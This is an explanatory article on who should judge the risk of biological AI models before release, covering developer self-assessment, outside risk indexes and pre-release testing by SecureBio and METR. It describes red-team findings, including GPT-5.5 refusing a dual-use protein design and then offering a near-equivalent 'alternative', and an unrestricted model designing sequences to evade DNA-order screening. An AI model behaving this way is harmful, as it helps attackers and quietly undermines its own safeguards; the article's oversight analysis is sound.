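# Who should judge the risk of a biological AI model before its release

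## What is judged before a biological AI model is released, and who could judge it?

Biological AI models, also called "biological design tools" or "BAIMs", are machine-learning systems trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA and protein sequences and protein structures. Researchers use them to predict how proteins fold, propose drugs and vaccines, and estimate the effects of mutations. Most pose no substantial risk of misuse, but a few could help someone make a pathogen spread more easily or evade the immune system. It matters who examines those few before the public can use them.

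Protein design is the most familiar use. RFdiffusion generates new protein structures to a specification, such as a protein that binds to a chosen target. Other models generate DNA sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers used the genome models Evo and Evo 2 to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and obtained 16 viable viruses in the laboratory. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a narrower model, EVEScape, built to predict which mutations let a virus evade immune responses.

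The same ability often has both helpful and harmful uses. Hanke and colleagues point out that a model that designs antibodies against an influenza protein could also improve the fit between a viral surface protein and host cell receptors. A capability of concern is something a model can do that could materially help cause large-scale biological harm. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) listed such capabilities, based on US categories of risky laboratory research. They regarded only one of their examples as fully realised and scientifically validated at the time: generating viral serotypes (immunologically distinct variants) that evade immunity. Other lists exist, but Chan and colleagues still find no clear, consistently applied boundary around the capabilities that matter most, so anyone reviewing a model today must first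 decide where that boundary lies.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, may discover that their models have biological abilities they never aimed for. The EVEScape team, by contrast, knew what their model was for before they trained it. Hanke and colleagues base much of their case for early review on this difference, though they concede that it is weaker for biological foundation models, broad models that other researchers adapt to many purposes.

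Biological models can also be cheap to train. DNABERT, a DNA model from Northeastern University, took about 25 days to train on eight graphics cards, according to *Biology AI Models Documentation*, a guide to a dataset kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey published in February 2026, found that reported training runs range from about one day on a single chip to those costing millions of dollars, and that the largest are still about a hundred times smaller than frontier AI training runs. Universities produce the vast majority of the documented models, although companies are far more prominent among the best-known ones.

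A small model can still be highly capable. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that purpose-built tools continue to outperform large foundation models on specific tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that data limits progress in this field more than computing power does. A reviewer who looked only at the largest training runs could miss a narrow model with a worrying ability.

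### Why the moment before release matters

How developers release a model determines how much control they keep. If they host it on their own servers, they can screen requests, log what users do and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Under managed access, they admit only users whose identity and purpose have been checked. If they release open weights, they publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them afterwards.

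RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) says that developers of general-purpose models can no longer enforce safety controls after an open release. Hanke and colleagues make the same point about biological models, where an open release also ends any chance of adding safeguards later or watching for misuse. If a laboratory learns a month after release that its model predicts something dangerous, it can fix the next version but can't recall the copies people already have.

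A safeguard inside the weights may not last either. Developers sometimes leave dangerous sequences out of the training data, but Epoch AI warns that someone who has the weights can recover the missing ability by fine-tuning the model on those sequences. Even if the developer keeps the weights private, outsiders may be able to retrain a model that is cheap to train and has public training code and data. In Epoch AI's survey, about 23% of models had open weights, but about 58% had open code for running the model and 46% had open training data.

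Openness has large benefits for research, so few people propose ending it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI in general, recommends tiers of release, with models released openly only where there is credible evidence that developers can mitigate the risks. Biological models do not seem to follow such a rule. Chan and colleagues cite a detailed assessment of 57 leading tools, which found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how accessible it was.

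A released model is not equivalent to a weapon. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* explains that someone still has to turn a digital design into physical genetic material, assemble it correctly and test it under the right conditions. Chan and colleagues know of no published study that has gone from AI design to a validated new human pathogen. A reviewer therefore has to estimate how much the model adds to one part of a long process, compared with the tools already available, which is much harder than establishing whether the model works.

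### Testing a model and judging its risk

An evaluation tests a finished model to see what it can do. A risk assessment is a structured judgement of how the model could cause harm and how likely that is, with or without such tests. People often use the two terms loosely, but the difference matters when deciding who should do each.

To evaluate a hypothetical model that predicts immune escape, testers might withhold mutations already known to evade antibodies and measure how highly the model ranks them. To assess its risk, a reviewer would ask whether public models already do as well, what laboratory skill a user would still need, how many people could obtain the model, and how bad the outcome could be. The reviewer could not answer any of these questions from a high test score, and may not learn much from a low one either if a user could improve the model by fine-tuning it.

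A risk assessment can also begin earlier than an evaluation, while the model is still a grant proposal, because an evaluation needs something to test. Evaluation methods are less mature for biological models than for language models. Pannu and colleagues describe multiple-choice tests, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) and trials in which people attempt a task with or without a model's help, but they found that the few published biosecurity studies mainly concerned language models. A model that outputs protein sequences can't answer multiple-choice questions. Some tests of its abilities would need laboratory validation with safe stand-in organisms, which Hanke and colleagues note is beyond the means of many academic developers.

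### Five steps, several possible judges

Review before release breaks down into five pieces of work:

1. Noticing that a model needs review. This requires a trigger, meaning a criterion that decides whether review happens at all, such as an intention to predict immune escape.
2. Testing what the model can do.
3. Judging the risk, given the test results and everything else known about the model and its likely users.
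4. Deciding on release. The choices include open weights, managed access, changes to the model first, or no release.
5. Checking that the developer followed the decision.

One body could do all five, but it doesn't have to. In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5 for about a week, with the filters on biological content switched off. OpenAI still decided whether to release the model. For university research, Hanke and colleagues propose that the lead scientist flag the model, that an institutional board support the review, and that funders also be able to start a review if they spot a problem in a grant application.

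"Who should judge?" is therefore several questions, and a judge suited to one step can be unsuited to another. The laboratory knows first what it is building, so it is well placed to notice that a model needs review, but it also has the most to lose from saying so. If it stays quiet and nobody else is looking, the other four steps never happen. How compliance can be checked depends heavily on the release decision. Managed access needs supervision for as long as the model is available, whereas with open weights a checker can confirm little more than that the developer published the agreed version.

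Four kinds of reviewer come up repeatedly in the debate.

Developers can assess the model themselves, alone or with advisers they choose, which is called self-assessment. They know the training data and the intended use better than anyone else, but they also want to publish, often quickly. They control the release unless a funder, an employer or the law restricts it.

An independent assessor is a person, panel or organisation outside both the developer and the government. SecureBio was an independent assessor for GPT-5.5. Such an assessor can bring specialist knowledge that a small laboratory lacks, but it can access the model before release only if the developer cooperates.

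Government institutes test AI models. Britain set up the first, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. The US counterpart is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes AISI as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates cutting-edge models. Governments also hold classified intelligence about threats, though Hanke and colleagues observe that national security officials have few channels for sharing it with academic or commercial reviewers.

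Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) review laboratory work with recombinant nucleic acids and biological hazards at research institutions. Many of the places where scientists build biological AI models already have an IBC, and these committees are used to reviewing projects before they start. They may not understand software, and Hanke and colleagues want training materials to help them assess computational research. US research policy also requires institutions to use an institutional review entity (IRE) for especially risky life-science research, which may or may not be the IBC.

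The first consideration in choosing among these four is expertise. A sound judgement requires knowledge of AI, biosecurity and national security together, which Hanke and colleagues call very scarce. The people who know most about a model also tend to have a stake in it, which creates a conflict of interest. Hanke and colleagues worry that academics may not flag a model if they could lose resources or future funding because of a review, and that companies may put commercial interests ahead of delaying a release. Speed matters too, since most models are harmless and a slow review holds up useful science or pushes it to places with weaker oversight.

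A less obvious ground for comparison is how hazardous findings are handled. A successful evaluation may reveal exactly what a model could do for an attacker. Such a result is an information hazard, true information whose spread could help someone cause harm, and each additional reviewer is another person who knows it. The last ground is the capacity of small laboratories. A requirement that a large company meets with a dedicated safety team could take up much of the time of a university group with a handful of members.

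### What happens now

Biological AI models face no binding, standard review before release. Hanke and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that neither academia nor the private sector had legally binding requirements or standardised frameworks for reducing misuse risk. The US research policy of July 2026 covers planned laboratory work that results from computational research but generally does not prohibit purely computational research, according to Butler Snow's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain of Function Research*.

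Epoch AI's February 2026 survey is the best evidence on what developers do voluntarily. The team searched Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and ChemRxiv for papers introducing biology models released since September 2024, and got roughly 34,000 results. Language models screened the titles and abstracts, then the full papers, and extracted details of each biology model. The final database holds 1,196 models. Researchers annotated 72 notable ones by hand and checked every entry that reported a safeguard.

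A measure counted as a safeguard only if it was a concrete action, such as removing dangerous sequences from the training data, restricting access or blocking hazardous outputs. Acknowledging that someone might misuse the model, or stating that the benefits outweighed the risks, did not count.

By that standard, 3.2% of all the models had a documented safeguard. This figure overstates how common safeguards are among biological models, because the database includes frontier language models, 95% of which have safeguards. Among the other models the share is 1.4%, or about 17 models, which matches the "fewer than 1.5%" that Hanke and colleagues report. Documented risk assessments (2.5% of all models) and risk-related evaluations (2.3%) are similarly rare, and frontier language models account for most of both. Excluding those language models, about a dozen systems have a risk assessment and about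 nine have an evaluation.

These figures cover only what developers wrote down, so a laboratory that consulted a biosecurity expert but never mentioned it appears to have done nothing. Epoch AI has little information about models that drug companies keep in-house. It did not test whether the safeguards work, and it redacts the safeguard entries in the public database, so outsiders must request access to check the count. Most importantly, the 1.4% is a share of all the other models, including the many that needed no safeguard. The survey does not give the share among models with a capability of concern, which would be more informative.

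Still, 17 is a small number for a field this size, and missing documentation probably doesn't fully explain why it is so low. Hanke and colleagues find that when biological models do have safeguards, developers generally choose them ad hoc, with no outside test of whether they work.

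## What happens when developers assess their own biological models?

Epoch AI's survey shows that few developers of biological AI models document any judgement of risk, and those who do have used very different methods. The Evo 2 team removed viruses from its training data and measured the effect. Google DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts about AlphaFold 3, and other developers wrote a paragraph about risk in the paper introducing their model. In each case, the judgement came from inside the team or company that wanted to release the model.

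### Leaving viruses out of the training data

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, built Evo 2 with the chip company NVIDIA and researchers from three Californian universities. They trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA, from more than 128,000 genomes. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the scientists left out pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms, and made sure the model would not give productive answers about them.

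Evo 2's developers then tested how excluding some viruses from its training data had affected the model. A genome model learns by predicting the next nucleotide in a sequence, so developers can check an exclusion by measuring how badly the model predicts sequences from the excluded group. They can also test how well it predicts the effects of mutations on a virus. The results appeared in Nature in 2026. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) reports that Evo 2 did worse at both tasks on human viruses. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* adds that prompts for the excluded viruses produced only random DNA.

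Few developers have done as much as Arc, whose team chose its safeguard before training, tested it and published the result, even though it showed a weakness in the model. Excluding the data presumably also made the model less useful to scientists with good reasons to study human viruses. But the tests covered the model only as Arc released it, with open weights, code and training data, and researchers later found that the effects of excluding data from an open-weight model can be partly reversed.

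The team also had more biosecurity expertise than most. Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and members of her laboratory helped with responsible development and deployment. A Stanford University publication list includes her as a co-author of the paper, along with Jaspreet Pannu, who led the work on capabilities of concern and also co-wrote the review proposal by Hanke and colleagues. As co-authors, however, these experts had a stake in the paper's success, so they were not independent assessors.

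Only the Arc Institute and its partners seem to have been able to stop the model's release. Arc announced the open release in February 2025, and Nature published the paper the following year. Peer review could still improve the paper's description of the safeguard, but it came too late to affect whether anyone could download the model.

EvolutionaryScale took a similar approach with ESM3-open, the openly released version of its protein model ESM3. It filtered out viral sequences and select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that the US government controls especially tightly. Hanke and colleagues report that omitting viral data from ESM3-open and the Evo models made them worse at tasks relevant to misuse while preserving their overall function. EvolutionaryScale decided what to filter and whether the result was safe enough to publish, and there is no sign that anyone outside the company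 could have blocked the release.

Data exclusion also depends on the developer's idea of what is dangerous, because the developer chooses which sequences to remove. A model can pass every test on the excluded viruses and still have a worrying ability that nobody thought to look for. An outside reviewer could miss it too, but two groups working separately are less likely to overlook the same thing.

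### Consulting experts before AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins, DNA, RNA and other molecules, and how they interact. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024) is Google DeepMind's own account of how it judged the model's risk. An internal responsible-development team worked with the AlphaFold researchers and outside experts to identify possible harms and benefits and the likelihood and impact of each. DeepMind's internal Responsibility & Safety Council reviewed the assessment and gave feedback on the release. Throughout development, the company consulted more than 50 experts in fields ranging from DNA synthesis and virology to national security.

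DeepMind assessed the risk of AlphaFold 3 by comparing it with other AI tools and with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that already contains structures from viruses and other pathogens. It concluded that the model would not materially increase risk compared with other readily available, state-of-the-art structure-prediction tools.

Comparing a model with existing tools is a sensible way to judge what it adds, but the result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If each release only has to be about as risky as the tools already available, a series of small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any single release seeming significant. Griffin and colleagues also call AlphaFold 3 "revolutionary" when they discuss its scientific value. It could be revolutionary for science and still add little risk, since better predictions of how drugs bind might do little to help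 an attacker. But a company announcing a new product has reasons to make both claims, and an outside reader would want to see the evidence that the added risk is small.

DeepMind published its procedure and conclusion. The account does not include the experts' advice, so readers can't tell whether any of the experts, who had no veto, objected.

Two outsiders disagree with DeepMind about what kind of model AlphaFold 3 is. Griffin and colleagues write that it is not a biodesign tool and can't be used to design a new protein. They argue partly on this basis that it needs a distinct approach. Shiying. H and ptnhean (2025), in *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, a collection they posted on an online forum, class it as a tool for designing both proteins and small biomolecules, with some ability to predict the properties of pathogens. If a rule required review of "design tools", DeepMind and these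 two outsiders would disagree about whether AlphaFold 3 needed review.

DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3 through its own free web service, AlphaFold Server, which blocks predictions for certain viral proteins. Griffin and colleagues present this screening as a narrow trial that could inform controls on more powerful models. Hosting the model made screening possible, but it also kept a valuable product under the company's control. According to *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, Nature's editor-in-chief appeared to cite biosecurity as a reason for publishing the AlphaFold 3 paper without open code. DeepMind never explicitly gave that reason. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs is turning the AlphaFold work into a business, so limiting access may have served safety, commercial interests or both.

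A company that assesses its own model can still refuse to release it. When Google DeepMind (2026) and Isomorphic Labs set out a joint approach to preventing misuse of their models in July 2026, Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that if a model neared a critical capability level without adequate safeguards, "then we would not be launching" (quoted in The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*). She added that no model had reached that level. This is a real commitment, but DeepMind decides where the level is set and whether a model has reached it.

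### A paragraph, or nothing

The researchers who built a model of virus genomes explain in *Protein Set Transformer* why they considered its biosecurity risk low, particularly for human pandemics. Only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans, and about 1% infect mammals. Four of the human viruses are on a US list of bioterrorism agents. The team did not train the model to account for which host a virus infects, and the smallest unit the model represents is a whole protein.

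The team mentions the precautions around AlphaFold 3, Evo and ESM3-open before giving its own reasons. Those reasons are plausible, but they rest on the model's data and design. The small share of relevant data in training may well leave the model with little ability on human viruses, as the researchers say is likely, but a test like the Evo 2 team's would be better evidence. The researchers judged their own model, and nobody outside the team appears to have had a say in its release.

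Even so, readers can examine and dispute this reasoning, which they can't do for the many models whose papers don't discuss risk. That omission is probably fine for a model that predicts, say, the stability of industrial enzymes, but it is much less reassuring for a model of human viruses.

The repository by Shiying. H and ptnhean gives a sense of how much the statements vary. In October 2025 they released a first draft covering between 10 and 20 biological tools and other AI models, with the developers' exact wording, so that other developers could see how their peers write about misuse. They sorted the developers' actions into eight categories:

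- acknowledging that someone could misuse the tool
- involving outside experts
- filtering the training data
- evaluating the tool for misuse before release
- adopting or writing a governance framework
- consulting the community
- recommending safeguards or further work
- publishing evaluation methods or results.

AlphaFold 3's developers get credit for acknowledging risk, engaging experts, evaluating misuse and consulting the community, but not for publishing their tests or results. A developer could acknowledge risk with one sentence in a paper, whereas publishing tests or results gives other scientists something to check.

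The repository provides useful examples but is little help in estimating how common good practice is. Its compilers started from public statements, so developers who wrote nothing are largely missing. They also recorded what developers reported doing without testing whether it worked. "Evaluated for dual-use risk" can therefore describe a thorough assessment or a brief one.

### The promises of 2024

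Protein designers have also tried to set a common standard for themselves. In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on AI safety, and discussions there and afterwards led to a public statement of values and commitments called Responsible AI x Biodesign. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* reports that more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries pledged to avoid research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse. Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) counts 154 signatories by mid-March 2024, and the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* later counts over 170. They include the institute's director, David Baker, who won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

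Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues report in *AI and biosecurity* (Science, August 2024) that the statement's signatories committed to developing methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and to carrying out those evaluations before release. The signatories also promised to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and to limit access to AI systems with "identified meaningful and unresolved risks". They otherwise support open access, according to The Decoder. In practice, each signatory has to decide which risks are meaningful and when they have been resolved.

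The commitments are voluntary, and no outside body appears to check whether signatories keep them. Signatories also agreed to report concerning research practices, so enforcement depends on colleagues who notice a problem and are willing to report it. That might work for a reckless project that many people know about, but it is less likely to catch a missing evaluation, because an outsider usually can't tell whether a laboratory ran one.

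Epoch AI's survey covered models released after the pledge and found very few documented evaluations. This is indirect evidence that the pledge did not make evaluation routine. It doesn't prove that any signatory broke the pledge, because many may have released nothing that needed testing.

Part of the difficulty is that the signatories promised to use methods that hardly existed. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* sets out the actions that members of the initiative recommended when they met again in January 2025. According to Hanke and colleagues, these included an interdisciplinary effort to develop review processes for before and after a model's development, which the community still needed in order to keep its promise.

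*Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, a commentary on the scientists' pledge, described it as having many general principles but relatively few concrete actions. It also suggested that the pledge might reassure the public and forestall onerous regulation. The prospect of avoiding such regulation gives the signatories a collective interest in the public believing that the system works, even if they are sincere.

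Some major developers did not sign the pledge at first. GeekWire reported that DeepMind's researchers were not among the early signatories, and that a company spokesperson pointed instead to Google's AI principles and to the consultation held before AlphaFold's release. A voluntary standard allows this, and DeepMind may well have done more than many signatories, but the public has no common measure for comparing them.

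### The case for leaving it to developers

A developer's main advantage is knowing the training data and the intended use, which matters most when the data are private. Trump and colleagues point out that outsiders may not be sure what a model can do when its datasets are proprietary or otherwise inaccessible.

Developers can also act at the best time, which is before training begins. They have to filter the data by then. They also have to plan for likelihood suppression, another safeguard that Hanke and colleagues describe, which penalises a model during training for learning harmful sequences. Adding safeguards after training generally takes more resources. An outside body that first hears of a model when the paper is ready is too late to recommend the safeguards that take fewer resources.

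Hanke and colleagues suggest "if-then" commitments, in which a developer decides before training how it will respond to a worrying evaluation result, such as by offering the model only through managed access. A team can agree to this more easily before it has spent a year on the model and planned its release.

Self-assessment also spares a harmless model from waiting for a committee, because the team can judge the risk while it works. Even Bloomfield and colleagues, who want legislation for the most advanced biological models, think that trying to control a large part of AI research would probably do more harm than good. They would leave most models to their developers. The disagreement is about the few models that might have a capability of concern, and whether developers can be relied on to recognise them.

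In a 2025 statement, UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, recommended self-governance for research with potential for misuse, including work that uses AI. It also encouraged researchers and their institutions to seek independent advice and oversight.

### Why critics think it is not enough

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that voluntary risk assessment "will not be sufficient" because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, developers often lack expertise in biosecurity, and there are no standard ways to evaluate the risk. They compare biological AI models with research on human subjects and on live Ebola virus, where society does not rely on scientists' voluntary promises alone. Those fields have formal oversight because one bad judgement could do great harm to people who had no say in it, not because scientists are untrustworthy.

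These critics have first-hand experience of self-assessment. Three of them co-wrote the paper on the first Evo model, and two signed the 2024 commitments as supporters. They argue that such efforts are valuable but not enough on their own, and their experience makes that argument harder to dismiss.

The pressure to publish also affects outside review. Hanke and colleagues note that many biological AI models are published without peer review, which might have revealed security concerns. A team can post a preprint and the model's weights on the same day, so strangers may download the model before any outside expert has read the paper.

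The gap in expertise is easy to underestimate because the best-known developers had unusual access to specialists. Evo 2 had biosecurity researchers among its authors, and DeepMind could consult dozens of specialists. A typical university group understands machine learning and perhaps protein structure. It can tell whether its model predicts viral mutations accurately, but may not know which predictions would be new or useful to someone trying to cause harm.

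Conflicts of interest are harder to fix. A scientist who flags her own model faces the consequences immediately. If she says nothing, probably nothing bad will happen, and if it does, the harm will fall mostly on other people. She may also misjudge the risk in good faith, because someone who has spent years building a tool for vaccine design will tend to think of its intended use rather than its possible misuse. The conflict may be stronger in a company, where the reviewers work for the same employer as the people waiting to launch.

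Defenders of self-assessment can reply that a laboratory whose model helped someone cause an outbreak could lose its funding and the trust of its peers, and that a company could lose much more. This probably does encourage care among famous institutions and scientists who have publicly signed a pledge. But developers would suffer these losses only after the harm, and only if investigators could trace it to a particular model. As of May 2024, Griffin and colleagues knew of no credible report that anyone had used or tried to use a biodesign model to cause harm. If no developer has yet suffered such losses, it is hard to know how strongly the prospect deters anyone.

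Concern for their reputation can also make developers less candid. A team that publishes a frank account of how its model might help an attacker invites difficult questions, which it could usually avoid by saying nothing.

Another reply is that weak self-assessment matters less if there is a later barrier. The signatories of the 2024 commitments call DNA manufacture a key checkpoint. Bloomfield and colleagues support mandatory screening of DNA orders but don't think it is enough. When they wrote, no country legally required screening, and they warned that even with such a requirement, a determined person might obtain dangerous material without detection. Researchers have since shown that protein-design tools can help sequences get past screening software, though they also strengthened the software in response.

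Checklists address the lack of expertise more directly. Hanke and colleagues propose a "quick scan" that would take developers through a first assessment, similar to one the Dutch Biosecurity Office offers for laboratory research. Some questions could be fairly objective. For example, it takes less judgement to say whether a team plans to train on a listed category of sensitive pathogen data than whether the finished model might become dangerous. Standard criteria with worked examples would also make it easier to compare different teams' answers.

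A checklist can't make developers answer honestly, but it does record their answers. If a developer wrongly ticks "no", a funder or journal could later check that claim, which is better than having no answer to check, provided someone does so. Hanke and colleagues also want at least two independent reviewers to consider each case, which would take the process beyond self-assessment.

Some of the largest developers now accept that they should not be the only judges. In July 2026 Owen Larter, Google DeepMind's director of frontier AI policy, said that leading laboratories agreed on the need for rigorous testing before release, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, told Axios the same week that he wanted more systematic regulation, funded by industry, staffed by technical experts and answerable to the US government.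 But he was talking about frontier AI, and most biological AI models are far smaller.

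## What can independent assessors add, and how independent are they?

An independent assessor can judge a model by reading what its developers have published, reviewing their confidential risk report, or testing the model. Anyone can read published papers, but a confidential review or a test before release needs the developer's cooperation. Outsiders have used published evidence to compare dozens of biological AI models, but the best-documented confidential reviews and pre-release tests are of general-purpose models.

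### Scoring 57 tools from the outside

In 2025 RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, the 57-tool assessment that Chan and colleagues cite. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, explains the method. The team defined eight categories:

- viral vector design (a viral vector is a virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells)
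- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
- genetic modification and genome design
- pathogen property prediction
- immune system modelling and vaccine design
- host–pathogen interaction prediction
- experimental design, simulation and automation.

The team found 1,131 tools by searching the literature and asking experts, narrowed them to 367 that might have frontier capabilities, and chose 57 to assess. They rated each tool on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, then combined the ratings into one score. A tool that anyone can download and run therefore scores as riskier than an equally capable one that barely works outside the laboratory that built it.

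RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 tools (23%) "Red", meaning the team recommended action, and 15 (26%) "Amber", meaning it advised considering action. The other 51% needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools can do things like predict mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. At least eight of the 13 Red tools (more than 60%) are open source.

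The team picked the 57 tools from those that already looked advanced, aiming to cover a variety of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities. The percentages apply only to that selection, so they can't be used to conclude that almost a quarter of all biological AI models are dangerous.

The great advantage of this approach is that no developer can refuse to take part. The 57 tools came from 24 countries, so no single government could have made all the developers submit them for testing. Scoring the tools on one scale also helps testers with little time decide where to start. Zakaria recommends evaluating and red-teaming the priority tools as an urgent next step.

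The approach has two large gaps. An assessor who relies on papers may miss an ability that the authors never looked for, or one that depends on private training data. Outsiders usually cannot score a tool until it is public, and the scores for the open-source tools in the Red band came too late to affect their release. Most of the 57 tools appeared in the 18 months before the research, so an index of this kind also goes out of date quickly.

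Other researchers can't easily check the scores either. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which finalist tools it covers. There is good reason to keep the list private, since it could guide someone looking for a dangerous tool, but secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to contest a bad score.

RAND is now building an observatory to replace the one-off index with continuous monitoring. Software would search the web for new tools, a language model would first screen their technical descriptions, and experts would review the ones that looked worrying. This would shorten the delay between publication and review, but not remove it. RAND also plans a calculator where developers would enter a model's characteristics and their release plans. They could use it before release, but the result would be a self-assessment,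 and RAND says it won't serve as a safety certificate.

### Reviewing a confidential risk report

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports with some of the sensitive material removed. Its February 2026 report covered Claude Opus 4.6, and SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, SecureBio called this external review "the first of its kind".

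In the public version, Anthropic describes how someone might use a model to produce a novel weapon, what its models can currently do, which precautions it takes and how large it thinks the remaining risk is. Public readers have to trust that the missing passages support the conclusion, which a reviewer with the unredacted text can check.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a different section of the same report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR additional non-public material for the review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

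Anthropic then planned changes to the report. METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that anticipated those changes, and promised a further update if the final wording affected its opinion. So an outside reviewer saw confidential evidence, disagreed in public and apparently got the company to revise its text. METR criticized the report's argument for low risk, but a weak argument for low risk doesn't prove that the risk is high. METR also published in May, about three months after the report, which would be too late to influence an open release.

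It is harder to tell whether SecureBio's review changed anything. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons and changes to redaction and to how the company reviews its risk reports. Anthropic could have made these changes for other reasons, so crediting SecureBio with them would be a guess.

Outside review of these reports is not yet routine. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, may request an external review of the August report but had not done so. Thezvi thinks it should request one next time.

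A recent disclosure shows why access to a company's records can matter as much as access to its model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the company's arrangements with outside contractors. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. The company used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the affected conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

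No test of a Claude model could have revealed this problem, because it was in how the company ran its systems. Anthropic also investigated it with its own staff and its own model. An outside reviewer with access to the transcripts could have checked whether the search missed anything.

### Testing the model itself

Specialists at SecureBio spent a week testing GPT-5.5. They gave it question-and-answer tests and longer tasks in which it used software tools. Three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience also spent about 22 hours talking with the model.

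SecureBio found that, on one set of tasks, GPT-5.5 would decline to help with a protein design that had both harmful and harmless uses, then suggest an "alternative" that met many of the original request's criteria. A tester who only counted refusals would have missed this.

Even with the content filters off, the model's training led it to refuse so many of the protein-design tasks that SecureBio could conclude little about its underlying ability. SecureBio also did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards, and said it was unsure how robust they were.

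OpenAI gave SecureBio better access to its next flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to a limited group of organisations in June 2026. This time SecureBio could also test a "railfree" version, without the trained refusals. In one task, the model had to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening of DNA orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version intended for release refused outright, while the railfree version scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before. The method it found was already known and would be inconvenient in practice. Still, testing only the release version would not have shown SecureBio what the model could do if someone removed the safeguards.

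After the limited release, SecureBio also tested the safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. SecureBio published the 66% figure even though it was unflattering to the company that had given SecureBio access.

SecureBio also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that described them, and on average it recovered 82% of the original tools' published performance. A laboratory that withholds a model's weights but publishes a detailed paper may therefore be protecting less than it thinks. The figure is an average over the tools in one test, so it doesn't show that the most worrying models are as easy to rebuild.

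There appears to be no published case of an outside body testing a biological AI model before release or reviewing its developer's confidential risk assessment, though this may have happened privately. If the cases above are the best available, most of the evidence on what independent assessors can do comes from a different kind of model.

Some of this should carry over to biological models. An assessor could ask for the model before release, choose the tests and publish the result. But a protein model usually has no trained refusals to remove, so the assessor would need tests more like those the Evo 2 team ran on human viruses. It could go further than that team by fine-tuning the model on the sequences left out of its training data to see how much ability returned. Because most biological models are small, the assessor could often run a copy on its own computers instead of depending on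 the developer's servers.

Few organisations could do this work. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) say in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio tripled its AI team in 2025 and added to its expertise in virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy. But developers also want such specialists as advisers and co-authors, as Evo 2's developers did, which leaves fewer free to assess models independently.

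### Who pays, who grants access and who may publish

An organisation can be outside a company and still depend on it. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has tried to address this with a standard called AEF-1. The assessors wrote these rules for themselves, as the protein designers did in 2024. SecureBio helped to write the standard, and the speakers at the forum's launch event also included staff from METR, RAND and Transluce, another AI evaluation organisation.

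SecureBio has published its own principles under the headings of AEF-1, with some additions. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others. It says it discloses which arrangement applies in every public report, never accepts funding that depends on the results, and gives no AI developer financial or organisational control over its work. It also discloses other conflicts of interest.

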